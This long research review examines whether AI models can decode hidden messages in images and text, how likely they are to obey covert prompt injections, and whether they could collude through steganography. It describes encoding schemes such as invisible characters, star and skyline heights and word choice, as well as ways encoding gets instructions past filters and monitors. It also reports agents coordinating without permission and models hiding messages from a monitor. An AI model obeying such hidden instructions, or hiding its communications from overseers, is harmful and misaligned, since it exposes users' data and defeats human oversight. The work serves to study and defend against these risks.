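Gemini had to find the hiding place itself, but it knew the code. *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, 2026) tested a reader that was given no rule at all. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5.1, a much more capable Anthropic model than Haiku, to draw 50 pictures that each hid a given short message, and let it choose the method. Fable draws by writing SVG, a format that lists every shape in a picture with its exact position, size and color. The researchers then showed a new session of Fable a screenshot, without the SVG code, and asked whether the picture contained a message and, if so, what it was.

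Dellinger (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, a Gizmodo news article, that the new session recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. Dellinger's wording leaves some doubt about whether Astra read Fable's drawings or its own. Either way, a difference of five messages could easily be chance.

One drawing shows a lake at night under 40 stars. Read from left to right, the stars spell "The monster acts on the moonshine module", with one star for each letter or space. Each star's vertical position encodes its character. A star 30 units down is a space, 35 is A, 40 is B, and so on in steps of five. The first four stars are at 130, 70, 55 and 30, which gives "THE" and a space.

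Fable's hidden messages were easier to read from the picture alone because it kept returning to a few methods. A drawing offers many ways to hide a letter, such as the height, width, tilt, color or spacing of any group of objects. If Fable had picked among these at random, the new session would have faced a long search. Kezin and colleagues found that Fable used height in 33 of the 50 pictures, and 23 of those were night skylines in which each building stood for a letter. They sorted the methods into five families, and in all of them each letter had its own visual element.

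This makes the search much shorter. A reader who tries height first will be right two times out of three. One who works through the five families from most to least common will need fewer than two tries on average, compared with three if all five were equally common. The details are also easy to guess, since the skylines run left to right and taller buildings stand for later letters. The reader still has to find the scale, but regular steps in height make that fairly easy.

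Fable was also reading messages it had written itself. A method that occurs to one session is likely to occur to the next, so sessions can use the same code without agreeing on it beforehand. The score of 39 out of 50 is best understood as a measure of how well Fable reads the kinds of code it would choose, and someone else's code might be harder. According to Dellinger, Astra preferred other methods, including Morse code and acrostics (messages spelled out by initial letters), so models differ in their habits. An outsider who wants to plant an instruction could choose a more unusual code, but would then have less reason to expect the model to read it. A monitor can also learn a model's habits and, knowing that Fable favors skylines, check those pictures first.

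Frontier models can also work out some unfamiliar codes. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports that Fable 5.1 solved a cipher of 64 numbers that had apparently gone unsolved for centuries. However, a cipher is visibly a message, so the model did not need to find it.

The image study's results are hard to compare with those for text because its decoders could use Python code to analyze the pictures. With Python, a model can measure every building to the nearest pixel, which removes most of the difficulty of extraction, the step at which GPT-5.4-mini often failed. The study therefore mainly measures whether a model can work out the rule when it has good tools for applying it. This is reasonable, since many models now work with such tools, but a model without them might do worse.

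It is unclear how much worse models are at reading hidden messages without Python. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a text file with the color values of a small picture, about 45,000 numbers in a row, without the picture's dimensions. They asked Astra to use no tools except to read the file. It guessed correctly that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades, and did so again when they changed the picture's width. This was an informal test of one very familiar image with nothing hidden in it, but it suggests that the newest models might still be able to read some hidden messages without Python.

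Like every end-to-end score, the score of 39 out of 50 also doesn't show whether Fable drew the message wrongly or read it wrongly in each of the 11 failures. The researchers give one example from each family, and the new session failed to read only the one that hid its message in the fill colors of the shapes, but a single example can't show whether the drawing or the reading was at fault.

Dellinger does not report how often the models "find" messages in pictures that contain none. All 50 drawings in the main result hid something, so a model that always answered yes would have got the first half of the question right every time. The 39 recovered messages are not in doubt, since a model would not get a 40-character sentence right by luck. But the false-alarm rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use such a model as a monitor. Suppose one picture in 1,000 hides a message, and a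 model finds 78 percent of the messages but also reports messages in 5 percent of the pictures that have none. It would then raise about 64 false alarms for every real find. The monitor's owner could discard many of these by requiring the model to state the rule and then checking with a program whether that rule produces the message.

### Reading on request and noticing unprompted

In all these decoding tests, someone told the model that there was a message or asked it to look for one, which ordinary users don't do. A user who uploads a picture of a skyline, for example, probably wants a caption, and the model has no particular reason to measure the buildings to look for a hidden message.

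There is some evidence that models often fail to notice messages they could read. Dellinger mentions a user of the social network X who needed rather leading prompts to get Fable 5.1 and Astra to identify the message in the stars. This is an anecdote about one picture, but the same two models recovered most of the messages when asked.

The companion evaluation by Tailor and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using each model as both decoder and monitor. One rule hid four bits in four choices between near-synonyms, such as "likely" for 0 and "probably" for 1. As a decoder given the rule, Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered the message from all 400 texts. As a monitor, it received only the question and the answer, and scored the answer from 0 to 10 for anything unusual or suspicious. It gave the same 400 texts an average score of 0.47, and most often a 0. Answers without a hidden message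 averaged 2.47.

The monitor thus rated the texts with messages as *less* suspicious than the ordinary ones. The ordinary answers did not respond to exactly the same questions, which may explain their higher scores. But the scores provide no evidence that Gemini detected the messages, which it could read perfectly as a decoder. These messages were only four bits long, and a word like "probably" is unlikely to strike a reader as odd. The word-length messages were much longer and forced the encoder into clumsy prose, which the monitor did detect as odd. A model needs to know where to look to read a message, but whether it detects one seems to depend mainly on how much the message distorts the text.

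Someone running a monitor can tell it to look for hidden messages in everything it reads, and accept the extra cost and false alarms. An outsider who hides an instruction in a web page can't count on the model to look for it. The outsider could add a visible hint, but the user might see it too. Two models working together need no hint if the receiver already expects a message.

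## How the ability grows with model size, training and reasoning

In 2023, the best public language model could decode one simple cipher but failed at a nearly identical one. By the autumn of 2026, models were solving ciphers that had gone unread for centuries. In between, developers made models larger, changed their training data, taught them to reason at length before answering, and gave them tools such as web search and a way to run code. It matters which of these changes improved the ability, because developers can test a larger model before releasing it, but a better prompt or an added tool can give the ability to a model that people already use.

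Most of the evidence concerns ciphers, so it is about extracting and reconstructing messages and says little about noticing them.

### Memory or method

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could undo a shift of 13 but often failed with a shift of 2, although a person who can undo the first can also undo the second. Given the sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it" in both ciphers, GPT-4 decoded the shift of 13 perfectly but decoded the shift of 2 as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

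The coded form of "they" was "vjga", which has four letters, so no shift could have produced "there". GPT-4 got some of the words right and filled the gaps with plausible English. It made similar mistakes with a shift of 13 when the sentence was unlikely, turning "Annathon" into "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users". The researchers attributed these mistakes to training on next-word prediction, which makes a model do best on tasks that are common in its training data and on answers that are likely sentences. In internet text, a shift of 13 is about 60 times more common than a shift of 2.

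These results suggested that the models relied more on memory than on applying a method. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) went further, concluding that models which answer without reasoning first can decode only messages encoded with methods that occur in their training data. All the models in that study had trouble with medium and hard ciphers. Some even did poorly on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, and on Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a group of five symbols, much as a five-bit hidden message does.

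But "memory" could mean that a model remembers particular coded strings, such as "Hello World" in Base64, or that it remembers the code and uses it to work out strings it has never seen. *Base64Bench*, a test from October 2025, helps distinguish the two. Base64 writes three characters as 24 bits, splits them into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a table of 64 symbols. The same letter can therefore be encoded differently depending on its position, so a letter-for-letter table won't work.

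The test used 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to long runs of random characters. Models had to encode and decode them without tools and with little or no reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, perfectly decoded 58 percent of the random strings of about 130 characters. It can't have memorized these strings or guessed their characters from the surrounding ones. If its errors were independent, it got about 99.6 percent of the characters right. The smallest models could handle some common words but none of the more random strings, which is what one would expect if they relied on memory alone.

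The two 2025 results probably don't contradict each other. *Base64Bench* tested new strings in a very familiar code, whereas the other study also used unfamiliar codes. Larger models had apparently learned a procedure for a code they saw very often in training, but were much less able to learn a new one when first given it.

*ICL CIPHERS* (2025) disguised ordinary tasks with a substitution cipher and left models to work it out from examples. It compared substitutions that could be reversed with ones that could not. Six models all did better with the reversible kind across four datasets. The gap was small, but it is hard to explain unless the models were partly deciphering the text.

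### Size, and what looks like a jump

*Base64Bench* also comes closest to testing the effect of model size. Smaller models mostly performed worse. Models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly useless, and those with 17 billion began to succeed. But the models came from different companies and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

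Newer models weren't always better either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9 percent of its encodings and decodings exactly right, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, got 73.7 percent. GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, got 65.8 percent. Three other Claude models have no score because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often. The test's author suspected that these three would have done best, so a chart of progress based on the scores may leave out the strongest models.

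Whether the ability grows smoothly or in jumps depends partly on how testers score it. If they count only perfect answers, steady progress on individual characters can look like a sudden jump. The table assumes that each character has the same independent chance of being right.

| Characters right | Perfect 20-character messages | Perfect 130-character messages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 0.0001% |
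| 99% | 82% | 27% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 88% |

A tester who used only the long messages would see no sign of the ability at first and then a sudden improvement. Counting near misses would have given an earlier warning. When *Base64Bench* also accepted answers that were 95 percent similar to the right one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 75.9 to 91.6 percent.

Some sudden jumps in ability are probably real. A model with the wrong rule usually decodes nothing, however carefully it applies the rule. Success at decoding without being told the rule could therefore stay near zero for several generations of models, then rise quickly once a model can find the rule. Claude-Haiku-4.5 improved sharply when Tailor and colleagues told it how to extract the symbols, which gives an idea of how much skill a model can have but be unable to use without the rule.

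### Reasoning before answering

The cleanest evidence that reasoning helps comes from an experiment that changed only the prompt. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on decoding words written in each of the 25 possible letter shifts. When the prompt described the task and showed an example, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When the prompt also had it write out its steps before answering, it averaged 32 percent. Size and training data cannot explain the gain, because the model was the same. Writing out the steps lets a model apply the shift to one letter at a time, which is easy.

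OpenAI later trained a model, o1, to reason in this way before every answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave o1 a subset of their 2023 tasks. Most of the performance gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. On the original set of ciphers, o1 did about as well with a shift of 12 as with the much more common shift of 13.

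Another task, very similar to reading an acrostic, was to form a word from the first letters of a list of words or, in the rare version, from the second letters. Earlier models did much worse on at least some of the rare tasks, but o1 scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters. This is encouraging for the use of models as monitors to read unusual codes, but worrying if we hope that models can't read such codes.

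Familiarity still affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely texts to 92 percent for the most likely, and on the less likely texts it again did better with the common shift. It also used far more tokens on the second-letter task than on the first-letter task, although its scores were almost the same. Based on accuracy alone, the two tasks would seem equally easy. The amount of reasoning a model needs can show whether it is improving after its accuracy can no longer rise.

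### Training on a particular code

Developers can also train a model on a code directly. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) tested 28 ciphers on up to ten models. They prompted the models to use each cipher and also fine-tuned them (trained them further on examples). They separately measured whether a model could translate ciphered text into English and whether it could solve mathematics problems while writing its reasoning in the cipher.

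Reasoning in a cipher was much harder than translating it. Models that could translate a cipher accurately often lost much of their accuracy in mathematics when they had to reason in it. They reasoned well in familiar ciphers such as the shift of 13, but even the strongest models struggled with obscure ones. Accuracy tended to be higher for ciphers that appeared more often in the models' original training data, and it improved only slowly as the researchers added fine-tuning examples.

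That slow improvement is the closest thing in this literature to a measured scaling law, but it applies to *reasoning* in cipher. It isn't evidence that *decoding* improves slowly, because the same models could already translate text in many of the ciphers they couldn't reason in.

### The historical ciphers of 2026

By 2026, models could decode more than what they had met in training. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). People did this with general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One user, the engineer Carter Church, took six hours to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals with GPT-6 Astra, and needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking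 or the period.

The best-documented case is a cipher from 1653, when Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, printed two lines of 32 numbers at the end of his book *Logopandecteision*. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, describes asking Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to solve an unsolved cipher whose answer would be easy to check. Fable looked at several, chose Urquhart's, and solved it in 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens without further help.

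Fable had to infer that the key was the book itself. The numbers come straight after 32 petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations, and he emphasizes the number 32. According to a poem beside the cipher, the reader will find "his own heart's wishes" in it, and the petitions repeatedly end with phrases such as "is the desire". Fable worked out a simple rule from these clues. The first number gives the position of a word in the first petition, and the first letter of that word is the decoded letter. The second number works the same way in the second petition, and so on.

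The first four numbers are 5, 3, 27 and 38, which stand for O, G, O and D. The full message is a rhyming couplet that asks God to uphold "King Charls the Second" and "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

Earlier codebreakers had tried frequency analysis, which looks for symbols that turn up as often as common letters do. It could not have worked, because the numbers don't stand for fixed letters and can't be decoded without the petitions. In the first line alone, the number 3 stands for G, R, E, O and A, and the letter D appears as 38, 8, 9 and 6.

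Fable apparently had no published solution to remember. It also could not have made up a suitable prayer and passed it off as the solution, because under the rule each number picks out one word in a printed book, and 64 first letters in a row would not form a rhyming couplet by accident. Memory surely helped in other ways, since book ciphers are an old idea and a model that knows some British history will recognize a royalist prayer when one starts to appear. But Fable still had to connect a particular poem, number and set of petitions.

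Fable then applied the same idea to a longer Urquhart cipher of 285 numbers, this time using the pages of another of his books. The fit was looser, with 44 of the 275 readable positions off by one to three words and the pages out of step by one from the 159th number onward. Allowing for such errors makes it easier to accept a false solution. But in the other 231 positions, the number pointed to the first word on the page that began with the required letter, as one would expect if the writer had searched each page from the top. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a false solution. Nine letters still made no sense, and Fable left them blank after trying several explanations, whereas GPT-4 had filled its gap with "cake" in 2023.

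### How much the solved ciphers prove

These successes show that current models can find unfamiliar rules, but nobody has published a count of the failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Jaff steered Fable away from the hardest problems and let it choose a promising one. Church points out that the traditional methods work but take a long time, and that historians usually have more important things to do. Many of these ciphers may have stayed unsolved because nobody had spent the necessary weeks on them.

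Tools also helped the models a lot. Fable searched the web and wrote programs to check its readings. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, says that AI is good at tasks with "lots of searching and testing", and Church similarly credits the model with "persistence". This kind of work needs a clear sign of success, which for a cipher is that the text turns into English. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, asks whether the data are online, whether custom code would help, and above all whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. A long hidden message in English meets these conditions, but a password of eight random characters fails the last one because a wrong reading would look just as good as the right one.

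The ability probably improved rapidly in 2026. Jaff had spent months trying to get other frontier models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success, and Breen writes that the kind of historical work now possible wasn't possible a year earlier. But Jaff doesn't think other models would necessarily fail on Urquhart's cipher. News of the first solutions may also have prompted more people to try, which would produce a burst of results even if the models had improved gradually.

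An earlier study from 2026, *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, suggests that models could already manage simpler ciphers. Antal, Pavuk and Zajac tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on encrypted postcards, mostly from the early 20th century, and found that GPT-5.2 could do most of the task acceptably, from reading the handwriting to solving the cipher. Their full paper, in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026), describes 1,010 images, of which 836 used substitution ciphers and only 15 used steganography, such as text under the stamp. The researchers chose typical examples for the tests and warn that the models may have seen the images in training, so the study doesn't provide a success rate for the whole collection.

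*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) controls better for what models remember from training. Its 191 tasks involve breaking modern cryptographic designs, which is much harder than reading an old letter. Researchers published an attack on one of the designs only after the models' training data ended. None of the models tested reproduced it, and they recovered the secret only when given far more data than the attack requires. The result is already dated because these models predate the autumn releases, but tests of hidden messages could use the same control, with encoding rules invented after a model's training ends.

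### Why there is no single curve

No published study seems to have given the same hidden messages to several generations of models with the same instructions and tools. McCoy and colleagues come close. They compared o1 with five earlier models on the same tasks, but those tasks used visible codes and the comparison stops in 2024. *Base64Bench* covers many models but only one standard code, and Karpov's comparison of 34 models is mainly about hidden reasoning. There is good evidence that models have improved, but there are no consistent measurements that a developer could extrapolate to the next model.

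Joining the separate studies together wouldn't produce one. A single model's score can change enormously when only the test changes:

| Model | What changed | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, letter shifts | Step-by-step reasoning | 0% on most shifts | 32% on average |
| o1, letter shifts | More predictable text | 47% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Base64 | Near matches accepted | 75.9% | 91.6% |
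| Claude-Haiku-4.5, hidden text | Help with extracting symbols | 7% | 79% |

Some of the difference between GPT-4's 32 percent and o1's 92 percent is progress, but much of it depends on which texts the testers chose, since o1 scored only 47 percent on the least likely texts. Adding results from the 2,358 problems in *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) would change the texts and ciphers as well as the models. The historical ciphers can't be included because they have no percentage score to compare.

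It is also uncertain whether decoding improves in step with general competence, as people who see no need for a separate test would expect. Reasoning models support their view, because the training that made models better at mathematics and programming also seems to have made them better at codes. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly outscored its successor in Base64, and the three models of roughly the same class that Tailor and colleagues compared on the same texts differed enormously. Differences that large make a model's scores on ordinary tests a poor guide to which hidden messages it can read.

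## Whether models that read hidden text obey hidden instructions

A model that decodes a hidden instruction may still decline to follow it, but two assistants complied in an informal test described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026). Howard gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz and asked for complete worked answers. One version of the quiz contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway.

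An extra algebra answer is harmless, but an outsider could use covert injection to hide a request for private files in the same way, in invisible characters or in the detail of an image. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't need to pick a victim. The wider term *prompt injection* covers any instruction, visible or hidden, that an outsider slips into content a model will process.

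Criminals have started hiding instructions for AI models in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another company, Sublime Security, observed on October 22, 2026. Financial controllers received fake invoices for about $88,000, along with an invisible, encoded instruction for any AI agent that handled their email. These reports are evidence that attackers think the method is worth trying, but they don't show that it works.

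### Three chances multiplied together

A covert injection succeeds only if the content reaches the model and the model decodes and obeys it. The chance of success is *r* × *d* × *o*, where *r* is the chance that the content reaches the model, *d* is the chance that the model decodes it once it arrives, and *o* is the chance that the model obeys it once decoded.

In a hypothetical example, a new model receives 90 percent of hidden instructions, decodes 90 percent of those and obeys 5 percent of what it decodes, so an attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4 percent of the time. An older model also receives 90 percent but decodes only 10 percent of those and obeys 30 percent of what it decodes, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. The new model is riskier, even though it is much less obedient, because decoding rose ninefold while obedience fell only sixfold. If training had cut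 obedience to 3 percent instead of 5, the new model's risk would have been about 2.4 percent, lower than the older model's.

The risk therefore rises whenever decoding improves by a larger factor than obedience falls. Better decoding can raise the risk most in models that decode badly. If a model already decodes 90 percent of messages, better decoding can raise the risk by at most a ninth, although changes in obedience could still have a large effect.

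Many hidden instructions need no decoding. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, one in a visible note to AI assistants. The software that extracted the page's text left out two of the instructions. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, because the software ignored the styling that made most of them invisible to people. For instructions like these, *d* is close to 1, and a model that can't decode anything is as exposed to them as one that can.

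An attacker might still encode an instruction to get it past a filter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter lets through 30 percent of plain hidden instructions and 90 percent of encoded ones. If the model is equally likely to obey either kind once it understands it, encoding succeeds more often when the model can decode more than a third of the encoded instructions that get through. Better decoding can therefore help attackers get around a filter that used to work.

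The three chances also affect one another. An honest user has little reason to hide a request, so concealment suggests that the instruction comes from someone else. A model that notices the concealment could be less likely to obey, although noticing made no such difference in Howard's test.

### Experiments with invisible characters

The main study of encoded instructions is *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026). Graves asked five models trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Half the hidden instructions spelled each letter in binary with two invisible characters, and the other half used a different invisible character for each letter. In some runs, the model could write and run Python code. A response counted as obedient only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. The table gives the share of obedient responses, from a total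 of 8,308 that includes responses to control questions with no hidden text.

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Python makes it easy to convert invisible characters into letters, but it gives a model no obvious new reason to obey them. The most likely explanation is that most of these models had been safe because they couldn't decode the instruction, and they lost this protection when they could run code. This is the clearest published evidence that better decoding can raise the risk.

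The rates in the table are much higher than an ordinary attacker could expect. They average over eight conditions, and in six of them the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) mentioned the hidden instruction. Some of these hints only named the characters, while others gave the full encoding rule. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't add such hints. Without hints, the models obeyed between 0 and 11 percent of the time with code and at most 1.1 percent without it. With hints and code, Claude Opus 4 obeyed every time under one of the encodings, and GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70 percent of the time under the other. Graves therefore treats the hinted results as a measure of what models can decode, and the unhinted results as a measure of how susceptible they are on their own.

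Other features of the experiment favored obedience. The hidden text was inside the user's own question, and models are supposed to do what users ask. The instruction was also harmless. The hints may have encouraged obedience as well as helped with decoding, since a model could take a system prompt that announces a hidden instruction as permission to follow it. The grading covered only the answers, so it can't distinguish a model that decoded the instruction and ignored it from one that never decoded it.

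Graves varied the wording of the hidden instructions, which gives limited evidence about obedience separately from reading ability. In some runs, the hidden text openly told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Claude Opus 4 obeyed this version less often than the polite one (23.9 percent against 32.0), as did GPT-5.2 (6.1 percent against 11.8), which suggests that training had made them wary of such language. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed it more often (59.6 percent against 43.7), but this may only reflect better hints, because the blunt version always came with the full encoding rule, while the figures for the polite version include runs with weaker hints or none. The decreases for the other two models are more convincing because they occurred despite the better hints.

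The encoding also mattered. GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions hidden with the letter-for-letter encoding, while Claude Opus 4 followed them reliably. Graves suspects that the companies' models split invisible characters into tokens differently, which would make GPT-5.2's result a failure at the decoding stage, but did not test this. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a document could include the instructions in both encodings.

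All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones probably decode better but have had more training against injections, so their rates could be higher or lower.

### What the developers' figures measure

Developers publish injection rates in *system cards*, the reports on testing that accompany new models. These rates include 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 5, but neither figure is the chance that a model will obey a given hidden message.

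The 8.5 percent comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The 4.8 percent comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model; the card includes Opus 5 for comparison. Anthropic's original Opus 5 card gives 2.0 percent. All three cards use versions of a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark grew out of a public competition in which people tried to write injections that worked on leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. For the benchmark, the testers kept attacks that had worked on several models.

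Each figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over many scenarios. On the larger version of the benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.4 percent of the time.

| Model | Earlier version (1,130 attacks) | Later version (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not reported | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 8.5% |
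| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

In these documents, "hidden" means placed inside something the model reads, not encoded. The Opus 5 card describes an injection as an instruction "hidden in tool results", such as the emails, web pages and files that an agent retrieves. OpenAI writes of instructions embedded in untrusted content. Dziemian and colleagues call an attack "concealed" when the model's final reply gives the user no clue about what the model has done. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a separate rate for encoded instructions, so the figures are best read as evidence of whether models obey instructions that need little or no decoding.

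The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is also hard to interpret. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Gray Swan tested Opus 5 without protections specific to prompt injection, but with general safety filters that pass some requests to an older Claude model.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own evaluation, attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent on Terra and 2.94 percent on Luna. The order was reversed on the earlier Gray Swan benchmark, where the rates were 20.0 percent for Sol, 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna.

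Anthropic's browser test comes closest to isolating obedience, because the testers chose 129 environments in which the model always sees the attack. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 5 followed 3.7 percent of the injections, compared with 31.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 followed 29.7 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, followed 0.9 percent. Obedience evidently doesn't rise or fall consistently with general ability, so a developer can't infer a model's obedience from its score on decoding hidden text.

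The value of *o* also depends heavily on the attacker. When Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same coding scenarios used to test it, 91 percent of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded when the model had no safeguards specific to injection. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, since real attackers don't know the exact setting in advance and risk detection with each try. Still, 0.05 may be a reasonable value for a stock attack but far too low for an attack by someone determined.

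### Images that make a model misperceive

Image detail that a user can't see may affect a model in two different ways. The picture may contain an instruction, for instance in lettering too faint for a person to notice or in a code like Fable's skylines. Anyone who knows where to look and how to decode it can read the instruction. Alternatively, someone may have adjusted the pixels slightly so that the model misperceives the picture and, say, takes a cat for a dog. Such a *perturbation* exploits the way a particular model processes images, and it contains no message that a person could read, even if they knew exactly which pixels had changed.

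Graves mentions research on an equivalent in text, where invisible characters that don't spell anything disturb a model's behavior by changing how it splits the text into tokens.

The three-part calculation doesn't fit perturbations well. They involve no decoding step, so testing whether a model can read hidden messages is a poor measure of its exposure to perturbations. The model may also never see an instruction that it could decide to ignore, so training it not to obey hidden instructions may not help much. To measure a model's exposure to perturbations, a developer has to test for them separately.

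### Remedies, and whether they weaken decoding

Software can remove invisible characters before a text reaches the model, which lowers *r* without changing the model's decoding ability. But Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would damage some Indic scripts and some emoji, which need them, and so recommends filtering only the patterns that known encodings use. Such a filter can miss other encodings. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found 130 that were invisible in all three. Some of these may be visible in other programs, so no fixed list is right for every display. Character filters also miss messages hidden in word lengths or first letters, because these use only ordinary characters.

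Graves also suggests treating it as suspicious when a model writes a program to decode invisible characters, the step that made the largest difference in the experiment. Unlike the filter, this measure would interfere with legitimate decoding, because a model checking a document for hidden messages would write much the same program.

Another remedy is to show users the text that the model receives. On Saxton's page, a user would have found the planted instructions next to the collection days. An encoded instruction would look like a run of strange characters unless a model or program decoded it, so good decoding makes this remedy more useful. The remedy works only if users read the text, but people hand documents to an assistant because they don't want to read them, and an agent that sorts a mailbox may process hundreds of messages that nobody opens.

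Training models to ignore instructions in data lowers *o* without requiring them to read less well. OpenAI used a separate model to generate injections and trained GPT-5.6 on them, then continued this approach with Astra. On OpenAI's internal test, 3.77 percent of injections in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 percent against Astra, an 18-fold reduction. If the same reduction applied to encoded instructions, it would outweigh any improvement in decoding for a model that could already decode more than about 6 percent of them, because its decoding rate could rise less than 18-fold.

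Whether it does apply is the most important open question here. There is some reason for optimism about models that decode by running code, because the decoded sentence then appears in a tool's output, where developers already train models to distrust instructions. But a model that has just decoded a hidden message may treat it as the answer to a puzzle, or as part of the task, as the assistants did with the sixth algebra problem. Testers could find out by giving a model the same instructions in plain and encoded form, and recording separately whether it decoded each encoded instruction and whether it obeyed.

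Developers also put safeguards around the model. Anthropic uses *probes*, which check incoming content for injected instructions, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both in place, none of the attacks in the 129 browser environments succeeded against Opus 5. In Anthropic's earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. A probe might miss an encoded instruction, but the action classifier doesn't have this weakness, because an attempt to send private files to a stranger looks the same however the request arrived.

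None of these safeguards requires a developer to make models worse at decoding. But if the developer strips out hidden text, a monitor that receives only the cleaned text can't report that someone tried to hide something. The developer can avoid this by giving the cleaned text to the agent and the original to a monitor that can't take actions.

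## Whether models can use hidden messages to coordinate

The best-documented case of AI agents coordinating without permission involved very little hiding. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, mostly in abbreviated English that anyone with access to the system could have read. In laboratory tests, models told to hide their messages from a monitor have often failed or needed help. These two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because the agents in the incident had a motive to coordinate but little reason to hide it, while the models in the laboratory hid their messages only because researchers asked them to.

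### What two models need

Two models need a motive and a shared encoding rule to collude through hidden messages. One model must write a text that carries the message without the monitor detecting it, and the other must notice the message and decode it. A model that reads hidden messages very well may still be unable to collude if no other model can write them.

Colluding models may have to encode their messages themselves, whereas an outsider can prepare a covert injection with ordinary software. Writing natural prose that carries a hidden message is often harder than reading the message. But the receiving model is willing to cooperate, and training it to ignore instructions from untrusted sources may not help if it trusts the sender.

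### Getting a message past a monitor

Motwani and colleagues made an early attempt to measure these abilities in 2024. They tested component skills, such as using common codes and settling on the same scheme without discussing it, as well as full exchanges monitored by an overseer. GPT-4 did much better than earlier models but was still limited. It often failed to undo a letter shift of 2, so it could not have used most codes reliably, even those agreed on with a partner in advance.

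A year later, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* tested this more directly. Under standard conditions, the leading models of the time could not hide even a short message in their output without a monitor noticing. They could do so when the researchers gave them extra help, such as a scratchpad the monitor didn't see and a chance to agree on an encoding scheme.

A scratchpad lets the encoder try out wordings and check them before it writes anything the monitor will read. An agreed scheme specifies what the decoder should look for and helps the encoder hide the message. Without one, the encoder has to pick a rule that its partner is likely to guess, such as using the first letters of sentences, and a monitor is likely to guess it too.

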